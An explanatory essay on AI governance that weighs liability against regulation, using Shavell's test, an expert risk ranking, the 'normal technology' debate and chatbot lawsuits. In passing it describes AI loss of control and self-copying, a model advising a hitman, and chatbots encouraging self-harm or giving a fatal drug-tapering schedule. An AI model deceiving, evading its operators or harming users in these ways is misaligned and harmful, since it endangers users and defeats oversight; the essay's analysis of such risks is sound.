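# Which AI risks need new governance tools, and which can existing institutions handle?

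## What can existing institutions do about a dangerous technology, and when do they fall short?

AI governance is the set of laws, agencies and private arrangements that societies use to try to control the harms of artificial intelligence. Much of it comes from existing institutions, meaning bodies and branches of law that predate modern AI. Courts order manufacturers to compensate the people their products injure, medicines regulators decide which devices may go on sale, and licensing boards decide who may practise law or medicine. These institutions keep their authority when software does the work. Legislatures have also begun to create new governance tools, meaning duties, powers or bodies that exist because of AI. People disagree about how many more are needed. Supporters of "AI exceptionalism" hold that AI differs enough from earlier technologies to need its own rules or institutions,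 while their opponents expect courts and regulators to adapt, as they did to cars and aircraft.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 bases its definition on the amount of computation used in training. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses the wider term "frontier AI", which includes the agents and robots that companies build on such models. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. It may create files, act on websites or, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), hand work to other agents. An open-weight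 model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Users can then change the model freely, including its safeguards, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies.

### The institutions already in place

Courts mostly act after harm has occurred, when the victim sues and a judge or jury decides whether the defendant must pay. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out the two basic rules. Under negligence, the more common one, a defendant pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. Courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. Product liability is the branch of this law that covers makers and sellers of defective products. AI companies have no general exemption. The *International AI Safety Report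 2026* (2026), an international expert review of the evidence on AI risk, lists tort law (which covers civil wrongs such as negligence), contract law and criminal law among the rules that already bind them.

Consumer-protection agencies and, in the United States, state attorneys general can sue on the public's behalf when a business deceives or mistreats its customers, without waiting for an injured customer to sue. Many now do this with AI products. The trade publication PYMNTS reported in *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) that attorneys general were relying on long-standing consumer, licensing, privacy and advertising statutes rather than new AI laws.

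A sector regulator is an agency responsible for one field, such as finance, medicines or aviation. It acts mainly before harm occurs, through permits, technical standards and inspections. Licensing boards regulate people more than products. They set the entry requirements for a profession, discipline its members, and can act against those who practise without a licence. Criminal law punishes individuals and sometimes companies, and the threat of prison applies even to wrongdoers who have no money to pay damages.

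Private insurers can work much like regulators. An insurer that can observe how careful its clients are charges the careful ones less, and Shavell shows that this pricing gives clients the same incentive to take care as liability would. An insurer that cannot observe care will usually sell only partial cover, and the incentive weakens. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of frontier AI, adds that liability insurance can discipline a developer only for harms the developer would otherwise have to pay for.

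### Kinds of gap, and what to do about them

Sometimes no rule covers the harm. In vitro fertilisation created such a gap in family law when it made it possible for one woman to give birth to another woman's genetic child.

In other cases, a good rule exists but nobody has the staff or information to apply it. Negligence law, in principle, covers careless AI developers. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a victim may struggle to trace an injury to a particular design choice, partly because developers do not publish full details of how they manage risk. It adds that responsibility may lie with the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the business that deployed it or the user. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes the same problem in lawsuits over bad legal advice from software, where proving fault takes technical experts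 and expensive pre-trial disclosure, if it is possible at all, and many providers have limited their liability by contract.

A rule may also act too late. Damages compensate people fairly well for a broken arm or a month's lost pay, but they do little about a collapsed dam and cannot compensate the people who died.

Governments have broadly four options. They can enforce current law, as the attorneys general in the PYMNTS report are doing. They can amend a law whose wording no longer fits. They can extend an agency's remit, for example by giving a medicines regulator the power to check diagnostic software after each update. Or they can create a new duty, power or agency. The choice should depend on why current governance falls short. If there are too few investigators, money or a power to demand documents would help more than a new statute that nobody enforces. If the law applies only after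 the harm, and that is too late, better enforcement will not solve the problem, and some control has to apply beforehand.

Some officials who apply existing law to AI evidently do not think it is enough. In September 2026, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced that a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general was urging Congress to set up a comprehensive framework for AI development (*Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

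An earlier count of the gaps reached the opposite conclusion. Brookings' *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?* reports a search of the academic literature by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, then a governance fellow at Arizona State University's law school. He found fifty places where American regulation had failed to keep up with AI or soon would. Only six were new problems that needed rules written specifically for them. In ten, AI had made a rule obsolete or would do so. For example, California requires a 20 percent insurance discount for safe drivers, which serves no purpose once the car drives itself. In thirteen, a rule covered the wrong cases or missed the right ones, as when Colorado's drunk-driving law treats the passenger of a fully autonomous car as its driver. In the other twenty-one, it was unclear how to classify the technology. Gutierrez concluded that adapting existing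 policy would mostly be enough, even for the six new problems.

The count helps counter the assumption that every AI problem is new, but it is a weaker guide to policy now. Its examples are self-driving cars, X-ray software and autonomous weapons, not agents or chatbots. It also weights every gap equally, whether the gap concerns an insurance discount or the control of weapons, so six gaps in fifty could still account for most of the danger.

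### Shavell's test

A better guide than counting is a test that Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, proposed four decades ago for risky activities in general. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares liability, which makes firms pay after harm, with safety regulation, which tells them beforehand what to do. Four things decide which is better:

- Who knows more about the risk. If the firm does, liability has the edge, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the firm. If the regulator does, regulation gains.
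- Whether the firm could pay. A firm whose assets fall short of the harm it might cause is "judgment-proof", and the part of the harm it could never pay for does not deter it.
- Whether the firm would face a lawsuit. Victims may not know who hurt them, or may each have lost too little to bother.
- Administrative cost. This usually favours liability, since courts incur costs only when harm has occurred, while a regulator has to be paid for every year.

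Suppose a chatbot causes 100 injuries a year, each costing the victim $50,000, and a safeguard costing $2 million a year would halve that number. The safeguard is worth buying because it would prevent $2.5 million of harm a year, and a firm that pays for every injury would buy it. But if only one victim in five sues, the safeguard saves the firm only $0.5 million a year. The firm does not buy it, and 50 people a year suffer injuries that would have cost less to prevent. At these prices, the safeguard pays for itself only if a strictly liable firm expects claims from at least four victims in five.

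The liability rule shifts that threshold. Under negligence, if courts regard the safeguard as the proper level of care, a firm that installs it owes nothing for the injuries that still happen. The firm then saves its whole legal bill, so the safeguard pays for itself once two in five victims sue, but not if only one in five does.

Courts could respond by awarding more than the victim lost. Shavell's formula is to divide the harm by the probability that the injurer has to pay, which here means $250,000 per successful claim instead of $50,000. The firm again expects to save $2.5 million and buys the safeguard. This is the economic case for punitive damages, which are damages above the victim's loss that courts award to punish and deter. But the remedy depends on the firm having the money. A firm with total assets of $2.5 million loses everything whether the claims come to $5 million or to half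 that, and the safeguard saves it nothing. (The same arithmetic applies, on another scale, to a catastrophe that would bankrupt even a large developer.)

A regulator could require the safeguard, which would work whether or not anyone sues. But the regulator would need to know what the safeguard costs and how many injuries it prevents, and a uniform rule will also apply to firms for which the safeguard costs more than the harm it prevents. For example, a rival whose chatbot injures only 20 people a year would have to spend $2 million to prevent $500,000 of harm.

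Shavell worked out the general version in a companion paper. In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a firm spends an amount *x* on care, the probability of an accident *p(x)* falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *h*. Society does best when the firm minimises

*x + p(x)h*.

If the firm has assets *y*, and faces a lawsuit with probability *q* when it does harm, what it actually minimises is

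*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*.

The two expressions agree only if a lawsuit is certain and the firm can pay in full. Otherwise the firm spends too little, though firms that pose greater risks still tend to spend more than safer ones, up to the limit of their assets. A regulator, by contrast, cannot see each firm's *h*, so it sets one standard suited to the average, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous.

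In Shavell's numerical example, whether liability or regulation works better depends on firms' assets and their chance of being sued. Potential harm ranges evenly across firms from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best single standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than that standard when firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90 percent chance of being sued, and also at $70,000 and 65 percent. At $60,000 and 50 percent, the standard does better. In the first two cases, using both does better than using either alone. A lower standard of $70 or $76 sets the minimum, and liability leads riskier firms to spend more. Shavell regards this combination as the normal arrangement, and notes that meeting a regulatory standard does not generally protect a firm from liability.

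Shavell also thought that practice roughly follows the test, but not exactly, since interest groups shape the law too. If a man fells a tree onto his neighbour's garage, it is clear who did it, he can probably pay, and no agency could know more than he does about that tree. Tort law handles such cases. Dams, asbestos and drugs with harmful side-effects can do more damage than their makers could pay for, often through illnesses that are hard to trace, and regulators oversee those fields.

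AI does not fit clearly under either liability or regulation. Developers usually know more about their models than any agency does, which favours liability, but harms are hard to trace and some providers could not pay for them. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, for example, describes a market where early-stage companies with limited funds often supply AI legal advice. These mixed conditions point towards using liability and regulation together, as Shavell recommends. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly finds tort law reasonably well suited to many of the harms that will come from using AI, but much weaker for governing the development of frontier models. One reason, from Shavell's later work, is that courts applying negligence ask how carefully a firm acted, and seldom whether it should have done less of the activity.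 He gives research and development as an example of conduct that is hard to bring within a standard of care.

Liability's advantage in administrative costs is not always large. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. The test also compares acting before harm with acting after it, which doesn't settle whether a new institution is needed. Medicines regulators, for example, have acted before harm for generations. An argument for a new agency therefore has to show that an AI risk needs regulation and explain why no existing regulator could do the job.

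### The risks in question, and how specialists rank them

AI risks range from the ordinary to the extreme. The most familiar are injuries from AI products and bad medical, legal or psychological advice. Others include disputes over the data that developers train on and the content their models produce, and failures in fields that already have regulators, such as lending, transport and hiring. Attacks by AI agents are further from everyday law. They include loss of control, where a system acts outside the limits its operator set and the operator cannot promptly stop it. Criminals or states may use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some harms would be too large for any company to compensate. Others, such as a race between developers or the concentration of economic power, are not caused by any one actor.

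*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed ranking of such risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then may revise their own. Of the 272 specialists from 37 countries who took part, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, those with relevant expertise divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that governments and companies add no AI-specific safeguards, and once assuming that they add "pragmatic", cost-effective ones.

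| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no added safeguards (95% interval) | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

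"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, cyber-offence and self-copying that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident, while "weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate use by people. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if no safeguards are added.

The order within the top five means little, since 0.05 of a point separates first from fifth and the intervals overlap. The absolute numbers need even more caution. The panellists were specialists in AI risk, many of whom volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion counted, and the second is a much lower bar. When the whole panel picked their three greatest worries,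 the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, but only 26.8 percent of respondents chose it.

The study's comparison of who is exposed to AI risks with who is responsible for them is more useful than its probabilities for choosing between old institutions and new ones. The panel judged users and the general public most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and put most of the responsibility on general-purpose AI developers and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues note that aviation and medicines have the same split, which mandatory standards, enforcement and liability help to address. They describe the equivalents for AI as "nascent or absent". "Absent" is too strong for consumer harms, since state attorneys general are already acting on them. It is more accurate for the risks at the top of the table, but the study did not cover which remedies would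 work on those or what they would cost.

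## Is AI different enough from earlier technologies to need its own rules?

Lawyers had much the same argument about the internet in the 1990s. The sceptics' classic text is *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), a talk in which Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a conference of internet lawyers that their field was not really a distinct subject. Many court cases involve horse sales, horse races or people kicked by horses. But a course on "the law of the horse" would be shallow, he argued, because the principles that decide these cases come from contract, property and tort law, which students learn better from a wider mix of disputes. He thought the same of cyberspace. He also doubted that lawyers understood computers well enough to write special rules for them, and said his own knowledge would be out of date in five years, "if not five months".

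Easterbrook advised getting the general law right and then applying it to networks, but he still wanted some changes. Internet addresses then went to whoever claimed them first, and he wanted proper property rights in them. He also wanted technical standards that would let a file carry its own terms for copying. Because lawmakers were likely to make mistakes, he thought the rights they granted should be easy to reverse.

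Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, thought that cyberspace could teach lawyers something about law in general. His example in *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) is the sale of pornography. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, so a ban on sales to children is easy to follow. Website operators at the time had no such way to tell. The ban had always relied on sellers being able to see their customers, which legislators never needed to write down and which was not true online. A government could respond by changing the ban or, because software can be rewritten, by requiring technology that lets websites identify children.

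Lessig's example suggests that it is more useful to ask which unstated assumptions current law relies on, and whether AI makes any of them false, than to ask whether AI is new. Colorado's drunk-driving law, for instance, relies on the assumption that someone in the car is driving it.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, extended the debate to robots. He wrote that courts that had struggled to find a metaphor for the internet would "struggle anew with robotics", according to the University of Washington's *Robotics and the law when software can harm you* (2015). Boing Boing's *Robots and the law* (2014) summarises his three reasons from an early draft: robots combine data with the power to do physical harm (embodiment), accomplish tasks in ways nobody can anticipate (emergence), and blur the line between a person and a tool (social valence). His conclusion was moderate.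 A commentary from the IEET, a technology-ethics think tank, defines a technology as deserving exceptional treatment if its spread would require systemic changes in law or legal institutions to preserve, or deliberately replace, an existing balance of values.

In *The path of robotics law*, Balkin (2015) objected that lawyers should not look for a technology's "essential characteristics" apart from how people use it. People may treat the same robot as a person for some purposes and as an object for others. Chatbots support his point, because people confide in them as they might in a friend, even though chatbots have no body and Calo's first reason therefore does not apply to them. Calo's point about emergence has held up better, and much of the current debate depends on it.

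### The case for treating AI as normal

In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest recent case against treating AI as exceptional in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal," like electricity and the internet, to mean that it is a tool and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policy. They later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

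Much of the argument concerns speed. Inventing a method, building a product and getting people to use it are separate steps, and the last is slow. Electric motors didn't show up in productivity figures until nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but its use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals that installed a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the software company Epic, found that it missed two-thirds of cases, partly because Epic had trained it on data showing whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

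On this view, institutions have time to adapt and can add rules as problems appear. After the Flash Crash of 2010, for example, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part, financial regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. But the figures on working hours are more than two years old and predate most of the agents now on the market, so they are weak evidence about how fast AI is spreading today.

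Narayanan and Kapoor also object to basing policy on estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is. Insurers can price car accidents because there have been millions of them. Nobody has a comparable record for AI disasters, so the estimates rest on personal judgment and vary enormously. This objection applies to the probabilities that Saeri and colleagues collected. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a contested forecast owes those people a justification they could not reasonably reject.

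In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the same authors name three marks of an "extraordinary" government response to a technology. Such a response tends to be precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because officials expect harm that no one has yet shown. It burdens people who are not directly responsible, such as a developer whose model a criminal misuses. And it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. A measure can be extraordinary without all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger the case for it should be.

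In the early days of the internet, the US government proposed or imposed broad restrictions that were later narrowed or reversed. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a guaranteed way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action later undid these restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

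The three marks are more useful for measuring how much justification a policy needs than for deciding whether AI is exceptional. Keeping a drug off the market until its maker has tested it is precautionary, for example, and hardly anyone finds that extraordinary. The second mark fits deliberate misuse, where the criminal is to blame, but not cases where the developer is directly responsible, as may well be true when an agent does damage that no user intended. So a statute requiring developers to test for loss of control would have at most one of the marks, while an emergency order against open-weight models, issued to stop misuse that had not yet happened, would have all three.

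Economists who share this scepticism tend to favour using existing rules before writing new ones. Stephen King, who helped draft the Australian Productivity Commission's submission to a Senate inquiry on AI, gives his own view in *The best way to regulate AI might be not to specifically regulate* (King, 2024). He wants regulators to begin by showing where current rules cover AI and by running test cases. Legislators should then amend any rules that do not fit, such as the approval process for vehicles or medical equipment. New rules should come last and be technology-neutral where possible, because rules written for a specific technology soon go out of date.

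This order is sensible for most consumer harms, but neutral wording does not guarantee neutral results, as the Colorado law shows.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation Needs a Light Touch* also warns about the motives of companies that support regulation. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a central AI regulator to a Senate committee, but an established company could bear the costs of such a regulator more easily than a new one. That is a good reason to examine any rule the largest developers support, although a rule can benefit established companies and still prevent harm.

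These arguments still leave room for new AI laws. A legal review in Jotwell points out that the normal-technology argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of harmful incidents, and whistleblower protections.

### The case for treating AI as an exception

According to Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the writer Derek Thompson agrees with the normal-technology view that AI's economic effects look ordinary so far: growth is average, unemployment is below five percent, and employment and wages are rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. But he considers the risks abnormal because AI acquires dangerous abilities that its developers did not foresee. He concludes that this justifies "extraordinary regulations"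 to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan complain that Thompson never says where such powers would stop, including whether every new model would need approval and whether open-weight models would be illegal. These are fair questions, but the two halves of his position are consistent, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves explain why. A hospital may need years to adopt a new system, while an attacker can start using it at once. Slow adoption across the economy is therefore weak evidence about the danger of misuse. Their case on misuse depends instead on the claim that society can strengthen its defences in time.

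The law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin had gone further than Thompson in 2024, arguing in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that governments should regulate AI as a technology, from the research stage onwards, as well as its particular uses. Their reasons are that AI develops abilities nobody programmed, works in ways nobody understands, can be copied cheaply, and increasingly pursues goals on its own. They recommend precaution because neither the harms nor the benefits are certain.

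Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, rejects the "normal technology" label outright. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) says the debate has concentrated on which rules to adopt and neglected what she calls legal infrastructure, the institutions and processes that produce rules and make them enforceable. Courts and tax offices can work because people, companies and plots of land appear in official registers. She argues that frontier models and AI agents need registers too.

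### Which differences hold up

Some AI models have abilities their developers did not plan. Arbel and colleagues mention that ChatGPT, trained as a language model, turned out to play chess well. Hadfield describes a model that researchers trained on examples of insecure computer code, which then advised people unhappy with their spouse to hire a hitman. Drugs have long had unexpected side effects too, and regulators manage these with trials. But Hadfield notes that drug companies can use established science to decide which risks to look for and how to run the trials. AI companies rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and the methods are largely improvised and keep changing. AI's unexpected behavior is therefore less new than the lack of a dependable way to test for it.

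Arbel and colleagues argue that this uncertainty justifies control before release. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, follows the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens in arguing that it makes such control a poor fit for AI, because nobody can identify the risks before people use the system. The choice should depend on whether society could recover from a mistake. A company can learn from complaints about a chatbot's bad travel advice, but waiting for evidence makes much less sense where the first serious failure could kill thousands of people. Both cases require better tests, but the body that develops them does not need the power to block a release. Several countries, including Britain and the United States, have already set up institutes to study such risks.

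The next claim, that one model can serve every sector, is also true, but electricity and computers are just as general. General-purpose models differ more sharply from earlier AI. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares them with systems that predict one thing, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Evaluators can check a single-task system against past cases with known outcomes, and others can repeat the check. A general-purpose model has no single task to check, and its score on a standard test may be a poor guide to how it performs in real work. Legislators often miss the distinction. For example, a New Mexico bill that covers systems that generate content requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output, which makes sense for a credit score but not for a chatbot's essay.

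Hadfield infers that governments may need to regulate the model itself, just as they regulate the electricity supply as well as appliances. Wang and colleagues would rather regulate uses, because writing children's stories, drafting contracts and checking code carry different risks. These uses share only technical features, such as the model's size or the computation used to train it, and rules based on those features apply widely but are only loosely related to the actual dangers.

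Rules on electricity supply make sense because a power surge is dangerous whatever people have plugged in. Some AI hazards are similar. For example, if a model is good at breaking into computers, every product built on it has that ability too. A rule about the model can address that hazard, and no bank or medicines regulator is responsible for all of it. Discrimination in hiring, by contrast, depends on what an employer does with the system, and employment regulators already oversee that.

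Opacity is two problems, one of which is scientific. Engineers can usually trace a failure in conventional software, even an aircraft's autopilot, to code that a person wrote, but nobody can yet do this for a large model. In this respect, large models are more like drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it acts, and evidence from patients made up for the missing explanation.

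The other problem is secrecy. Companies have always had secrets, but researchers can test a car's safety by buying one and crashing it. Hadfield explains that testing a chatbot from outside leaves more unknown. A tester can find out whether it encourages self-harm in reply to a given message, but cannot see how often users write such messages or be sure that the company has not changed the model since the test.

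Law can do more about secrecy than about the missing science. In 2023 Hadfield and two co-authors proposed a national register of frontier models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how large a model is, what data they trained it on, how they tested it and what risks they know of. They would not have to meet any safety standard. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was on the register, so the government could halt its use quickly by suspending the entry. The register largely avoids the objection that forecasts are unreliable, because officials can want the information without believing any particular estimate of the risk of catastrophe. The power to suspend is more contentious and would need rules about what evidence is sufficient.

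People who argue that AI needs its own rules because it moves fast often conflate how fast it improves, how fast organisations adopt it and how fast people can copy it. Copying is very fast. Arbel and colleagues give the example of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that fits in a file of about 140 gigabytes, which a home connection can download in little more than an hour. But other software is just as easy to copy, and automated trading had outpaced its regulators by 2010. Easterbrook made the same complaint about computer networks in 1996 and concluded that lawmakers should not tailor rules to something that would soon change. His argument is strong against writing technical details into a statute, but weaker against letting an agency set and revise them.

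Hadfield doubts that agencies could keep up even then, because most of the knowledge is inside the companies. With Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, she proposes "regulatory markets". The government would set an outcome, for instance that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to develop a biological weapon than existing non-AI tools do. It would then license competing private firms to work out the necessary tests and requirements, and each developer would choose one of these firms as its overseer. This would depart much further from existing institutions than a register would. Officials would also have to be able to tell a strict overseer from a lax one, which takes some of the expertise that governments lack.

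Finally, nobody can sue an AI agent, and the person responsible for it may be hard to identify. Animals can't be sued either, but the law has long held their owners responsible, and someone injured by a horse can usually find out whose it was. Hadfield considers an agent whose user has told it to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling goods online. It might sign supply contracts, rent a warehouse and hire people. A supplier who is never paid may have no way of discovering who sent the agent. This is the kind of gap Lessig described, because contract law relies on being able to identify the other party, and an agent can make that impossible.

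Hadfield proposes registering agents much as states register companies, with a public record of who must respond to a lawsuit. Businesses would have to check the record before dealing with an agent. This would work better for commerce than for crime, since an agent can break into a computer whether or not it is registered. Hadfield also thinks the law may one day let agents own property and answer lawsuits in their own name. Users could then send out large numbers of agents with too little money to pay a judgment, and she accepts that such agents would need assets or insurance. A register of agents would be a new governance tool, but an existing office could run it, as governments already register cars, companies and pesticides.

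### A position between the two

In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani as the three launched a research organisation called STABL. The paper classifies views of AI by how seriously they take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles to that transformation. According to the paper, many AI chief executives take only the transformative power seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Some of the industry's strongest critics share this view and therefore concentrate on slowing the technology down. Other people treat today's professions and regulators as fixed and insist that AI fit around them. The paper's example is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

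Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on the models. They think existing institutions provide stability but also need serious reform. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will delay the benefits, so Kapoor and colleagues ask whether drug testing could be faster, perhaps with more use of computer simulation.

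This adds a third option to the choice between old and new institutions, since an existing regulator may need rebuilding even where AI has caused no new harm. The position is less developed on dangers. The authors recommend a broad range of defences and consider resilience the most neglected.

Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in 2025 that releasing powerful models openly strengthens society's defences if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Measures such as incident reporting help whichever view is right. Deciding who may release a powerful model is harder, because a policy that reduces the danger on one view can increase it on the other.

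## Can product liability handle injuries caused by AI systems?

Liability is well suited to many chatbot injuries under Shavell's test, but an American who sues over such an injury has to fit the case into claims that courts developed for physical goods.

In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California over her death. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If that is true, they could try four main claims.

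### Four ways to sue

To win a negligence claim, the parents would have to prove that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this caused the death. Courts can judge the level of care with a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that under this formula, a defendant is liable only if the precaution would have cost less than the expected harm. Suppose a filter for dangerous dosing advice costs $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of such a death from 30 to 10 percent. If a court values the loss at $10 million, the filter prevents $2 million of expected harm a year, and a developer that leaves it out is careless.

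A design-defect claim is about the product rather than the developer's conduct. Under the usual "risk-utility" test, the parents would have to show that OpenAI could reasonably have made ChatGPT safer, given the cost of the change and how much less useful it would make the product. If they argue that ChatGPT should refuse all questions about medicines, OpenAI can reply that many people would lose helpful information. A narrower change would be easier to defend, such as refusing to write withdrawal schedules for drugs that are dangerous to stop.

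California also lets some claimants argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The family in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the best-known case against the company, makes this argument, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). With this argument, the family doesn't have to show how the chatbot could have been designed more safely, but OpenAI could answer that ordinary users have no settled idea of how safe a chatbot should be.

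A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes a product differ from its intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. Liability is strict, meaning that it applies even if the maker was careful. A claim of this kind would probably not help the parents, because everyone who uses a given version of ChatGPT uses the same model, and a bad answer usually comes from how the developer trained it. They might have a claim if OpenAI had built a filter for such requests and a server fault had switched it off during their daughter's conversation.

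To prove failure to warn, the parents would have to show that OpenAI knew or should have known of the danger and gave no adequate warning, and that such a warning could have changed what their daughter did. A general notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes doesn't warn anyone that stopping a particular drug can cause fatal seizures. Herbosch doubts that developers can fully explain the risks of complex systems. But a chatbot, unlike a leaflet, can give the specific warning when a user asks the dangerous question.

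OpenAI could argue against any of these claims that the user was partly to blame. Herbosch thinks responsibility should depend on how well the user understood the risk. A doctor who treats a patient based solely on a chatbot's analysis should be held responsible for that choice, since the doctor has the training to check the analysis. OpenAI's argument is much weaker against a patient who asked the chatbot because she did not know the answer herself.

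### Products, speech and other people's posts

Strict liability for defects applies only to products, and courts have disagreed about whether online services are products. In the litigation over social media and teenagers' mental health, a California state court held that the platforms were not products, but let the claimants sue for negligence. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), however, a federal court partly rejected the companies' "all or nothing" argument that their platforms fell outside product liability law, and let some claims about design and warnings continue.

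The dispute matters less than it might seem, because a claimant who loses it can usually still sue for negligence, and the risk-utility test for design defects is close to the negligence standard anyway.

The first important ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument and let most of Garcia's claims proceed (Campbell, 2025, *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*).

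Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product so far as Garcia complained of defects in the app rather than ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The title of one commentary, *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, makes the decision sound more final than it was. Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, says Conway drew on an opinion in which Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that the First Amendment covers algorithmic output when no human is involved. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the decision.

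Conway's distinction between the app and its ideas is easy to apply to some features. A company can check users' ages, or end a conversation about self-harm and show a crisis line, without taking a position on any idea. The distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot that agrees with everything its user says. Its agreeableness is a design choice, but the user experiences it only through the chatbot's words.

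Developers have a weaker defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. A California court described it in *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) as immunity for speaking or publishing "third-party content". A chatbot composes its own sentences, so its developer cannot easily argue that they are third-party content, though the argument might be stronger if the chatbot simply reproduced a web page. Even social media companies, which do publish other people's posts, have not always succeeded with this defence. In November 2025, a California judge again rejected it and sent three cases to trial, as Atkins (2025) reported in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*.

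### Did the chatbot cause the harm?

Causation is a harder problem than either of these defences. Many of the people in these cases were ill or in distress before they wrote to a chatbot, and some might have died whatever it replied. The woman with epilepsy might have tapered off her drug anyway, using advice from a website.

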